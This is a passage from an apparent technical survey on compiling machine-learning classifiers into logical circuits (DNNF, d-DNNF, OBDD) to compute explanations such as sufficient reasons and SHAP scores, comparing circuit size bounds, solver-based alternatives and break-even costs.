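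3. Replace the gate with "false" and repeat until the circuit accepts nothing.

Each round removes at least one gate, so there are at most s rounds. If the circuit is deterministic, it accepts each positive instance in only one way. Step 3 then removes exactly the instances in the rectangle, and the rectangles do not overlap.

To prove that a function has no small DNNF circuit, it is therefore enough to show that covering it takes many balanced rectangles. For d-DNNF, it is enough to show this for covers whose rectangles do not overlap.

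### Functions that are hard for every split

One function on an n × n grid of features outputs 1 when every row and every column contains exactly one 1. It has n! positive instances, one for each permutation. Within one rectangle, the first group must always supply the 1s for the same k rows and the same k columns, because otherwise some combination would leave a row or column with two 1s or none. A rectangle can therefore contain at most k! × (n − k)! of the n! permutations. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) uses this limit to show that every DNNF circuit for the function has a size exponential in n.

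A more natural classifier outputs 1 when every row and column contains *at least* one 1. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* shows that this classifier is just as hard to compile. The permutations are its positive instances with the fewest 1s, and a polynomial-time algorithm can restrict any DNNF circuit to such instances. A small DNNF circuit for this classifier would therefore yield a small one for permutations.

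This classifier is also a small random forest. For a 16 × 16 image, 32 trees each vote 1 if a particular row or column contains a black pixel. Another 31 trees always vote 0, so a majority requires all of the first 32 to vote 1. Such forests grow only polynomially with the size of the grid, while the equivalent DNNF circuits grow exponentially. OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNF circuits also grow exponentially, since each can be read as a DNNF circuit.

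However, the exponential lower bound is small for small grids. De Colnet's proof gives an explicit bound of about 1.18ⁿ gates for an n × n grid, so the circuit for permutations needs at least 14 gates for a 16 × 16 image and at least about 15 million for a 100 × 100 grid. The smallest circuits may be far larger, but the theorem does not rule out compiling a classifier with a few hundred features.

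Bova and colleagues give a function with a faster-growing lower bound. Its features are the possible edges between n points, and it outputs 1 when the chosen edges complete none of the triangles on a particular list of O(n²) triangles. The formula is therefore short, but every DNNF circuit for the function has size at least 2^(cn²) for some constant c > 0. Since the number of features is also proportional to n², this bound is exponential in the number of features rather than in its square root.

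Sometimes determinism alone makes a circuit large. In another of their examples, the function takes an n × n grid of 0s and 1s. It outputs 1 if the number of rows whose count of 1s is divisible by three is odd, or if the same is true of the columns. An OBDD that reads the grid row by row can check the first condition with O(n²) nodes, and one that reads it column by column can check the second. Joining them with an or-gate gives a small DNNF circuit, but the or-gate is not deterministic because some grids satisfy both conditions. Every d-DNNF circuit for the function has exponential size. A bank could use the small circuit to find the nearest approved applicant, but could not rely on it to count or to compute SHAP scores.

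Allowing a compiled classifier to make some wrong decisions does not always keep it small. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (2020) studies the size of circuits that only approximate a function. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) proves that a function with a small DNNF circuit can require an exponentially large d-DNNF circuit even to approximate it.

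### Thresholds with very large weights

A single neuron can also be too hard to compile. In the smallest case of de Colnet's construction, the neuron has four features in a 2 × 2 grid and outputs 1 when

5a + 9b + 6c + 10d ≥ 15

In binary, the weights of a, b, c and d are 0101, 1001, 0110 and 1010. The first two digits show the feature's column and the last two show its row. The threshold, 1111 (15 in decimal), has one 1 for each row and each column. Both permutations add up to exactly 15, since a and d give 5 + 10 and b and c give 9 + 6.

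Suppose a rectangle has a and b in one group and c and d in the other. If it contained both permutations, it would also contain the mixture of a and c, whose total is only 11. More generally, swapping parts between two instances whose totals equal the threshold gives two new totals that still add up to twice the threshold, so unless both equal the threshold, one falls below it. De Colnet shows that if swapping parts between two permutations leaves both totals at the threshold, the results are also permutations. Covering the neuron's positive instances is therefore at least as hard as covering the permutations, and every DNNF circuit for the n × n version has exponential size.

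Hosaka and colleagues proved a similar result for OBDDs in 1994. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues give a simpler proof in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014). They use nearly the same weights on a 2n × 2n grid and require the total to be at most K. In any feature order, the running total can at some point have at least 2ⁿ different values, and the remaining features can still bring each of them to exactly K. No two of these totals can share a node, because any settings of the remaining features that bring the smaller total to exactly K take the larger one over the limit. The OBDD therefore has at least 2ⁿ nodes in every order.

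These results are consistent with the O(nW) construction for integer weights, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, because W is very large here. For a 16 × 16 grid, de Colnet's neuron has a threshold of 4,294,967,295 and W is about 73 billion. Adding a row and a column multiplies W by about four. A neuron with 256 weights of at most two digits has a W of around 25,000 or less, not counting the threshold, and its OBDD is correspondingly small. The hard neurons therefore have no equivalent with small weights.

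Large weights do not always make a neuron hard. Abío and colleagues point out that

30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007

is the same function as 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5. They also prove that OBDDs stay polynomial when every weight is a power of two, even if the largest weight is exponential in the number of features.

Splitting every weight into powers of two, as that result suggests, does not always give a small circuit for the neuron. A weight of 9 would become 8 + 1, with a separate copy of the feature for each part. The OBDD over the copies is small, but it accepts inputs in which two copies of one feature disagree. Requiring the copies to agree can make the size exponential again. This must happen for de Colnet's neurons, because if the resulting DNNF circuit were small, forgetting the extra copies would give a small DNNF circuit for the original neuron, and none exists. Abío and colleagues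 use the copies to write formulas for SAT solvers, which do not need a compiled circuit of the whole neuron.

They also observe that in industrial problems the limit K usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables, so the diagrams are unlikely to be exponentially large. The same should hold for trained neurons with rounded weights.

### Translating one family of classifiers into another

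De Colnet and Marquis, in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (2023), compare eleven families of classifiers and logical languages. For every pair, they determine whether each member of one family has an equivalent of polynomial size in the other, and whether a program can find it in polynomial time. The table gives the results for five of the eleven:

| From | To decision tree | To random forest | To boosted trees | To binarised neural network | To DNNF |
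|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest | No | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boosted trees | No | No | – | Yes | No |
| Binarised neural network | No | No | No | – | No |
| DNNF | No | No | No | Yes | – |

Each "yes" means that a polynomial-size translation always exists and can be computed in polynomial time, and each "no" means that a polynomial-size translation does not always exist. So for any pair of these families, if polynomial-size translations always exist, they can also be found in polynomial time.

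One positive result is a quadratic-time translation from the kind of boosted trees that XGBoost produces to the kind that AdaBoost produces. In AdaBoost's kind, each tree has a weight and votes +1 or −1. XGBoost's kind looks more general because each leaf has its own number, and the classifier adds up these numbers.

Suppose a tree adds 3 to the total if A = 1 and 5 if A = 0. Let T be the tree that votes +1 if A = 1 and −1 if A = 0. Then (3/2) × (T + 1) is 3 when A = 1 and 0 otherwise, and (5/2) × (−T + 1) is 5 when A = 0 and 0 otherwise, so their sum equals the original tree. A larger tree needs one such voting tree for each distinct non-zero number at its leaves, and the constants from all the trees are combined into one extra tree for the whole ensemble. An explanation algorithm for AdaBoost's trees can therefore also explain XGBoost's.

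Translating boosted trees into a random forest is harder. Each tree can be replaced by as many identical copies as its weight, but a tree with weight one million then becomes a million trees. De Colnet and Marquis show that for some ensembles, every method causes exponential growth. Their proof relies on weights with an unlimited number of digits. If the number of digits is fixed, the translation is polynomial in theory but still impractical.

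In the opposite direction, boosted trees cannot compactly represent the odd-number classifier from earlier, which has a small OBDD and hence a small DNNF circuit. Each leaf of a tree contributes a fixed amount when all the tests on its path succeed, so the ensemble compares a weighted sum of "and" terms, one per leaf, with a threshold. De Colnet and Marquis cite Goldmann's 1997 theorem that, for large enough n, any such sum for this classifier needs at least (1/4) × (4/3)^(n/2) terms. At n = 100, this formula gives about 440,000 leaves, compared with 199 nodes in the OBDD.

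The last column matters most for explanations, and only decision trees have a "yes" there. They are also the classifiers that least need compilation. Forests and networks are not guaranteed to have small circuits, so whether a particular one does depends on its structure.

### Formulas with small treewidth

One kind of structure that does guarantee small circuits is low treewidth. A simple case is the previous section's classifier that rejects two neighbouring 0s, now with n features:

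(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙ)

After testing the first i features, a program needs to store only the value of xᵢ, because no later clause contains the features before it. An OBDD that tests the features in this order therefore has at most two nodes per feature and at most 2n − 2 in total, or 198 for 100 features.

Treewidth extends this idea to formulas in which more features interact. A formula's *primal graph* connects two variables whenever they occur in the same clause. If this graph has treewidth k, sets of at most k + 1 variables, arranged in a tree, can divide the formula into pieces. Fixing the values in one of these sets leaves the pieces on different sides with no unfixed variables in common, so a decomposable and-gate can join them. Each set has at most 2^(k+1) combinations of values, and about n sets are enough for n variables. The size of the d-DNNF circuit is therefore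 roughly n × 2^(k+1), linear in the number of variables and exponential only in the treewidth. With 1,000 variables, this is about two million for k = 10 and 2 × 10¹⁸ for k = 50.

*Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation* gives a similar guarantee for circuits of low treewidth, so the guarantee is not limited to classifiers written as CNFs. In 2025, de Colnet and colleagues extended the guarantee from clauses to other constraints, such as "an odd number of these features are 1", if each constraint has an OBDD of constant width in every variable order. A majority vote among many trees does not qualify, because the width of its OBDD grows with the number of votes to count.

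The guarantee depends on how one measures the formula. A single clause with 100 literals has a primal treewidth of 99, because all its variables are connected in the primal graph, but an incidence treewidth of 1. Low incidence treewidth is also enough for small d-DNNF circuits, but not for every language. *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF* (2025) shows that, for OBDDs extended with decomposable and-gates, some formulas of incidence treewidth k require a size in which the exponent of n grows with k. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016) proves the same kind of growth for all DNNF circuits when k is the modular pathwidth, a less restrictive measure. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, n × 2ᵏ is about a million, while nᵏ is 10³⁰.

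A similar calculation shows how much shared features can enlarge a compiled random forest. Suppose a compiler processes 100 trees one after another. Between trees, it has to keep track of the number of votes so far and the value of every tested feature that a later tree will test again. If there are never more than ten such features, it has to distinguish at most 101 × 2¹⁰ = 103,424 situations. But in an ordinary forest any tree may test any feature, so with 50 features the compiler may have to store the values of nearly all of them, which can occur in up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations.

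A formula with high treewidth can still have a small circuit. A majority vote over 101 features has a treewidth of 100 when written as a CNF without auxiliary variables, because every pair of features occurs together in some clause. The OBDD for the same vote has only 2,601 decision nodes.

### Counting without a circuit

The languages that allow fast counting all represent a function by sums and products. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether every function that is easy to count has a small circuit of sums and products. *Marginalisation* means adding up a function's outputs over all the ways to complete a partial instance. For a Boolean classifier, this is the same as conditioning and then counting.

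A function can be easy to marginalise but have no small circuit, assuming that counting problems in #P cannot all be solved in polynomial time. One such function is a list of conditions, each requiring that an odd number of certain features are 1. For example, one condition might concern A, B and C, and another C and D. These conditions are linear equations, so a program can solve them by elimination. Each independent equation halves the number of positive instances, so the two equations in this example leave 4 of the 16 possible instances. Fixing some features simplifies the equations, and the remaining instances can be counted in the same way.

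With a small circuit, a program could count the positive instances separately by their number of 1s. It would store a list of counts at every gate and combine the lists at and-gates by convolution, much as the SHAP algorithm does. In the example, one positive instance has a single 1, two have two 1s and one has three. Elimination does not provide these separate counts. Broadrick and colleagues prove that finding them is #P-hard for their function, so a small circuit would make a #P-hard problem easy.

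For this function, the list of equations is already a good compiled form for some explanation queries, such as checking a candidate reason. But the equations do not make SHAP scores easy to compute if the features can have arbitrary independent probabilities. SHAP scores are as hard to compute as expected outputs, and one could recover the separate counts from expected outputs under such probabilities. Broadrick and colleagues also prove a partial converse. On an idealised machine that calculates exactly with real numbers, every function whose multilinear polynomial is easy to evaluate has small arithmetic circuits. Evaluating that polynomial at a list of feature probabilities gives the expected output. This suggests that someone who needs SHAP scores loses little by looking only for circuits, though arithmetic circuits are more general than d-DNNF.

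The result also partly answers a 2013 question about *extended affine decision trees*, which allow such odd-number conditions and support fast counting. Some of these trees have no equivalent d-DNNF circuit of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Other size comparisons no longer depend on such assumptions. Bova and colleagues proved a gap between DNNF and d-DNNF, Vinall-Smeeth proved one between structured d-DNNF and SDD, and *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves one between SDD and OBDD. In 2016, Bova and colleagues still listed as unknown whether every DNF has a polynomial-size d-DNNF circuit. The negative answer given earlier assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and their grid function does not remove that assumption because its small representation is a DNNF circuit, not a short DNF.

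## When is the one-off cost worth paying?

Suppose a program takes C seconds to compile a classifier. After that, each query takes some time on the circuit, and it would have taken some other time on the original classifier. The total time is the same with and without compilation when the number of queries reaches

N = C / (time per direct query − time per compiled query)

Compilation saves time from then on. If queries on the circuit are no faster than direct ones, it never does.

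One of the Bayesian network classifiers described earlier took 24,374 seconds to compile in 2019 and 30 seconds with the algorithm in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit saves one second per query. The time saved then equals the compile time after 24,374 queries for the slow compilation and after 30 for the fast one.

One compiled classifier can answer several kinds of query, so the time saved on each adds up. If a bank gives every applicant a sufficient reason, which saves one second, and a full set of SHAP scores, which saves a minute, the time saved makes up for even the slow compilation after 400 applicants.

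The formula measures total computing time, but a bank may care more about how long applicants wait. Compilation can run overnight, before anyone asks for an explanation. A bank that promises explanations within a second might therefore compile its classifier even if doing so increases total computing time.

### A measured case

Few studies report all the numbers in the formula, but *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) does. It uses a binarised neural network to predict whether house prices in a block of Californian homes are above average. The network has 13 yes/no features and one hidden layer of 13 neurons. Five features record where the block lies relative to the ocean, and the other eight record whether a number such as the median income is above average.

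Bertossi and León first turned the network into a CNF with 2,391 clauses, which took 1.3 hours. Converting the CNF into an SDD and then into a d-DNNF circuit with 18,671 nodes took only 0.83 seconds. The CNF was slow to build because they avoided auxiliary variables. Forgetting those variables later could have made the circuit non-deterministic. Their program instead substitutes the formulas for the hidden neurons into the formula for the output neuron, and uses a SAT solver to keep the result short.

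They then computed all 13 SHAP scores for up to 100 blocks, using the circuit algorithm described earlier:

| | Uncompiled network | Compiled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One-off compilation | None | 1.3 hours |
| Scores for 100 blocks | 7.7 hours | 4.2 minutes |
| Average per block | 277 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Compilation took about 4,681 seconds and saved about 275 seconds per block, so it broke even after about 17 blocks.

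This result depends heavily on the direct method, which applied the SHAP formula by brute force. With 13 features there are only 8,192 possible instances, fewer than the circuit has nodes. Bertossi and León had already stored the network's output for every instance, and a program can use such a table much more efficiently. To explain one block, it takes each feature in turn and computes two versions of every entry, one using the block's own value and the other averaging over both values. Each round halves the number of original entries and doubles the number of versions, so the table stays the same size. After 13 rounds, it contains the expected output for all 8,192 sets of known features. This takes about 106,000 steps, and combining the results into scores takes about 53,000 more. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, which is faster than the circuit, so the compilation would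 never have broken even against this method.

With 40 features, a table would have about 10¹² entries, too many to be practical. A circuit could then be the only exact option, but this experiment doesn't show whether the compiler would finish. Building the CNF can take exponential time, and it took over an hour with only 13 features. The CNF's treewidth was 12, the highest possible for 13 variables, so the size guarantee for formulas of low treewidth would not have helped.

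The scores also average over all 8,192 instances as if they were equally likely. Five of the features encode a block's position relative to the ocean, and each block has exactly one position, so only 5 of the 32 combinations of those features can occur. About 84% of the instances in the average are therefore impossible.

### Explaining without compiling

The main alternative to compilation is to call a solver for each instance. A program writes the classifier as constraints, fixes some of the instance's feature values, and uses the solver to look for an instance with those values and a different decision. If there is none, the fixed values guarantee the decision. For the neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, the solver finds no instance with A = 1, C = 0 and output 0, so those two values guarantee an output of 1.

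The greedy algorithm for sufficient reasons works as before, except that a solver call replaces each test on the circuit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of calls is linear in the number of features. Each call can take exponential time in the worst case, but it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

The type of solver depends on the classifier. Marques-Silva reports that SAT solvers suit decision lists and random forests with majority voting. Boosted trees add up numerical scores, so researchers use MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy all the compulsory clauses while maximising the total weight of the optional clauses satisfied. The compulsory clauses describe the trees, and the weights represent the scores at their leaves. With the fixed values held in place, the solver searches for the instance on which another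 class scores highest relative to the original class. If the original class still wins there, the fixed values are sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this approach on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. Their boosted trees had 50 trees per class, and they used a laptop to find a sufficient reason for every prediction. They also explained small neural networks using a solver for *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP), which handles linear constraints on whole and real numbers.

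For the neural networks, they measured the time to find a contrastive reason together with the features that must stay fixed for the change to work. For the neuron and the instance A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, one such explanation is "change C to 1 and keep B at 0", which makes the output 0 whatever A is. The program first finds the contrastive reason {C} and the counterfactual 101. It then finds a sufficient reason for the decision on 101 that includes C = 1, which is B = 0 and C = 1.

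*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports times for computing sufficient reasons on random forests. Much larger neural networks require a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input alters the decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) applies one to image classifiers with up to 17.2 million parameters.

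| Classifier | Solver | Time per explanation | Guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests, seven datasets | SAT | 0.08 to 15.7 seconds, by dataset | All instances |
| Boosted trees, 50 per class | MaxSAT | Mean 1.5 seconds, median 0.27 | All instances |
| Neural networks, up to 1,121 parameters | MILP | Mean 0.31 seconds, median 0.08 | All instances |
| Convolutional network, 17.2 million parameters | Verifier | Mean 1.2 or 1.8 hours, by dataset | Small changes only |

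The guarantee in the last row, for handwritten digits, is much weaker because it only covers changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range in the pixels outside the explanation. Each average is over only three images. The explanations contained 457 of the 784 pixels on average. For 249 of those, the verifier reached its 60-second time limit before determining whether the pixel was needed, so some may be unnecessary.

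The program by De Palma and colleagues also reuses work between the checks for a single image. Successive checks usually differ in only a few pixels, so the program saves the cases into which the verifier split the previous check and starts the next check from them. Together with a faster search for counterexamples, this made it up to 16 times as fast as earlier methods on small networks. The saved cases are specific to the image, so the program can't reuse them for a new one.

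Solvers currently handle larger classifiers than compilers do. In Ji and Darwiche's comparison, an existing compiler took 55 minutes on a forest of 100 shallow trees with only seven features. Marques-Silva, who helped develop modern SAT solvers, calls the limited size of the classifiers that compilation can handle "a major drawback". But solver-based software has gaps too. PyXAI, a library that explains tree-based classifiers, still lacks finished algorithms for sufficient reasons on boosted trees, according to its documentation page *Sufficient Reasons*. It instead offers reasons that are easier to compute.

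A circuit also has to save time compared with these solvers. If a direct answer takes 1.5 seconds on average, an hour of compilation saves time only after at least 2,400 queries. A large bank could reach that number in a day, but a hospital that explains a few diagnoses a week might never reach it.

### Searching and counting

A SHAP score depends on how many instances get each output, so finding one counterexample with a SAT solver is not enough to compute it. The usual direct method for such queries is a *model counter*, a program that counts a formula's satisfying assignments. Many model counters search in much the same way as a top-down compiler. The main difference is that a compiler records the search as a circuit, while a counter keeps only the number.

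Compiling a formula may therefore take about as long as counting its satisfying assignments once. If so, and if counting on the circuit takes almost no time, compilation breaks even after just over one query. A single SHAP score can require about 2n counts, so compilation could save more time than it takes before the program finishes explaining the first applicant.

This estimate is too favourable to compilation if most queries fix many features, because the remaining formula is then much easier to count. Storing the circuit also takes memory, and a compiler may run out of memory on a formula that a counter can handle. Still, it generally takes far fewer counting queries than searches for a single reason to justify compilation. Masina and colleagues saw the same pattern with their circuits for arithmetic tests.

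| Query | Solver for each instance | Compiled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | One call per feature | Polynomial on d-DNNF |
| One nearest counterfactual | One optimisation | Polynomial on DNNF |
| All nearest counterfactuals | Repeated calls | Polynomial delay on DNNF |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Repeated optimisation | Still NP-hard on OBDDs |
| SHAP scores, independent features | Needs counting | Polynomial on d-DNNF |

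Compiling a circuit can also be worthwhile when a query has many answers. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the nearest counterfactuals for their boosted trees, treating all values between two neighbouring thresholds as one. The program reached its five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases, and the longest list it completed had 17,697 entries. With a DNNF circuit for the opposite decision, the program could produce the list with only a polynomial delay between entries, but compiling such a circuit for these trees might itself take too long.

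Solvers find a smallest sufficient reason by using the fact that every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. In the earlier example, the bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. Consider an applicant who has all three. The solver starts with no contrastive reasons, so it tries the empty set. This doesn't guarantee approval, and the failed test leads to a contrastive reason, say {guarantor, job}. The solver then tries a smallest set that shares a feature with this reason, say {job}. This also fails and leads to {guarantor, savings}. The smallest set that shares a feature with both reasons is {guarantor}, which does guarantee approval. The same procedure can run its tests on a circuit, which makes each test faster but may not reduce the number of rounds.

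### When something changes

A bank normally has to recompile after retraining, because even one changed decision can invalidate an explanation. If the retrained neuron output 0 for 110, then A = 1 and C = 0 would no longer be sufficient for the decision on 100.

The time between retrainings limits how many queries each compilation can serve. If a bank retrains every week, a compilation that takes 24,374 seconds and saves one second per query has to serve about 3,500 queries a day to recover the time spent compiling. Because the new circuit takes almost seven hours to produce, the bank also needs another way to explain decisions in the meantime. It should keep the old circuit in case someone asks about a decision made before the change.

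Some changes are easier to handle, such as when a bank raises the threshold of a classifier that is a weighted sum with integer weights. The method described earlier builds a diagram in which each node stores a running total, and it uses the threshold only at the end. If the bank has kept the diagram from before unnecessary nodes were removed, it only has to replace the final outputs. For example, raising the neuron's threshold from 1 to 2 leaves 110 as the only positive instance.

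Studying a subgroup requires no recompilation if fixed feature values define it. For instances with C = 0, conditioning the neuron's circuit on that value leaves A ∨ (¬A ∧ B). Conditioning takes linear time, and the result is still a d-DNNF circuit.

A constraint that links several features is harder to add. Suppose the bank learns that everyone with B = 1 also has A = 1. With OBDDs, it can write this rule as a diagram with two decision nodes in the classifier's variable order. Because the orders match, it can join the two diagrams with "and" in polynomial time. This removes 010 from the positive instances and leaves 100, 110 and 111.

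To find sufficient reasons under the rule, the program instead gives all impossible instances the output 1, as explained earlier for numeric features. For the instance 110, B = 1 is then sufficient by itself, because it implies A = 1, and A and B together guarantee a positive decision.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can join every pair of d-DNNF circuits with "and" into a single d-DNNF circuit. Placing an and-gate on top of the two circuits usually fails because they share variables, so the gate is not decomposable. A polynomial-time method that worked for every pair could also join two OBDDs with different variable orders, and checking the result for consistency would then solve the NP-complete problem mentioned earlier.

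One short rule is still manageable. A program can add the rule "if B then A" by conditioning the circuit f in two ways:

[¬B ∧ (f with B = 0)] ∨ [B ∧ A ∧ (f with A = 1 and B = 1)]

This circuit is decomposable and deterministic, but it contains two conditioned copies of f. Adding ten such rules one after another could produce 1,024 copies. Repeated joins can also make OBDDs grow exponentially, though a program can merge equal nodes along the way. With many rules, it may be better to add them to the original formula and recompile.

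All these changes are easier to handle with a solver. A program can add a constraint to the formula before the next call. After retraining, it only has to write the new classifier as constraints. A bank that often retrains its classifier or changes its rules may therefore prefer a solver, even if the bank has many decisions to explain.

### Reducing the cost of compilation

Simplifying the formula before compilation can make both the compilation and the later queries faster. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* tests this on 1,425 formulas. The most effective method removes variables whose values are determined by others. Take the formula

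(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (c ∨ d ∨ a) ∧ (c ∨ d ∨ b)

The first two clauses make a the opposite of b, so the program can remove a and record how to restore it. The remaining formula is equivalent to c ∨ d. It has six satisfying assignments over b, c and d, the same number as the original formula has over all four variables.

Some simplifications common in SAT solving would give wrong counts here because they preserve only whether a formula is satisfiable. For example, they can replace a ∨ b, which has three satisfying assignments, with "true", which has four over the same two variables.

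Removing determined variables let the compiler finish 55 more formulas, at an hour per formula, than it did without any simplification. Drawing random satisfying assignments from the resulting circuits was up to ten times as fast as with a milder simplification that keeps all the variables. The formulas were not classifiers, but encodings of random forests also contain many determined variables, such as the trees' votes. Removing those before compilation would avoid having to forget them later. The program should keep determined features, however, because an explanation may need to mention the fifth ocean category even if the other four determine it.

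A bank can also divide the compilation among several processors. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* splits a formula by fixing some of its variables in different ways. Each worker compiles some of the resulting cases and keeps the circuits in its own memory. No two cases can be true at once, so a deterministic or-gate can join all of them. The experiment counted how many formulas from a 2025 competition each setup could compile within 15 minutes:

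| Setup | Formulas compiled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler | 76 |
| 1 worker | 69 |
| 2 workers | 83 |
| 4 workers | 91 |
| 8 workers | 96 |
| 127 workers | 113 |

A single worker was slower than the ordinary compiler because splitting the formula takes extra time. For some of the harder formulas, the speedup was almost proportional to the number of workers. Others took longer to compile, probably because the split prevented the compiler from choosing a good order for the variables.

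Using more workers to compile the circuit shortens the wait but usually increases the total processor time. If 127 workers finish ten times as fast as one, they use almost 13 times as much processor time. A bank that pays by the processor-hour would then need more queries to break even.

Distributing the circuit across machines often slowed queries that needed little computation, because sending messages took longer than the calculation. The slowdown was worst for a query that sets one variable at a time and must wait for every worker to reply before continuing. The greedy algorithm for sufficient reasons is similar because each test depends on the result of the previous one. If the circuit fits on one machine, it is probably better to give every machine a full copy and send different applicants to different machines.

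SHAP scores are better suited to a distributed circuit. At most one of the workers' circuits outputs 1 for any instance, so the classifier's output is the sum of their outputs. Since SHAP scores are additive, each worker can compute the scores for its own part, and a central program can add them up after a single exchange of messages.

### Storing explanations

Explanations can also be computed in advance and stored. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) describes POEM, a program that does this for image classifiers. POEM prepares explanations for 5,000 images. For each image, it generates similar images, records how the classifier labels them, and trains a small decision tree to imitate those labels.

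When a new image arrives, POEM looks for a stored image that is close to it. The classifier must give both images the same label, the new image must lie in the region where the program trained the tree, and both must follow the same path through the tree. If POEM finds a match, it uses the stored tree to explain the new image. Otherwise, it creates a new explanation and stores it. For neural networks, the results were:

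| Images | Match found | Reported time | Time from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.8% | 15 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Clothing | 99.4% | 13 seconds | 282 seconds |
| Letters | 72.2% | 51 seconds | 299 seconds |

Russo and colleagues report time savings of 83% to 96.5% across all their tests. These figures apparently leave out the images for which POEM found no match. For the letters, 27.8% had no match, and creating their explanations from scratch would alone add 83 seconds to the average time. Including them raises the average to about 120 seconds and lowers the saving to 60%.

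The break-even formula applies here too. If each stored explanation takes as long as one made from scratch, preparing 5,000 explanations for the digits takes 13 days of computing and breaks even after about 5,600 requests. Preparing only 500 still gives a match for 88% of images and breaks even after about 600 requests.

The larger problem is that these explanations are not guaranteed to hold for the classifier, because the tree only imitates it on a sample of similar images and the two may disagree on others. *FAME* (2026) points out that even explanations guaranteed for a substitute may not hold for the original classifier. A compiled circuit avoids this problem because it gives the same output as the classifier for every instance.

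A bank could instead store sufficient reasons that a solver has proved. Each reason is valid for every applicant who matches the feature values it lists. For the neuron, once a program has found the reason "A = 1 and C = 0" for instance 100, it can reuse it for 110 without calling the solver again. Adding "B = 1 and C = 0" and "A = 1 and B = 1" gives a list that covers every positive instance.

The list is in effect a partial compilation into prime implicants. The bank runs the solver and adds to the list only when an applicant matches nothing on it, so it never has to compile the whole classifier. For some classifiers the full list would be exponentially long, but the bank only needs reasons for the applicants it has. If many of them have similar values on the important features, a short list may cover most of them.
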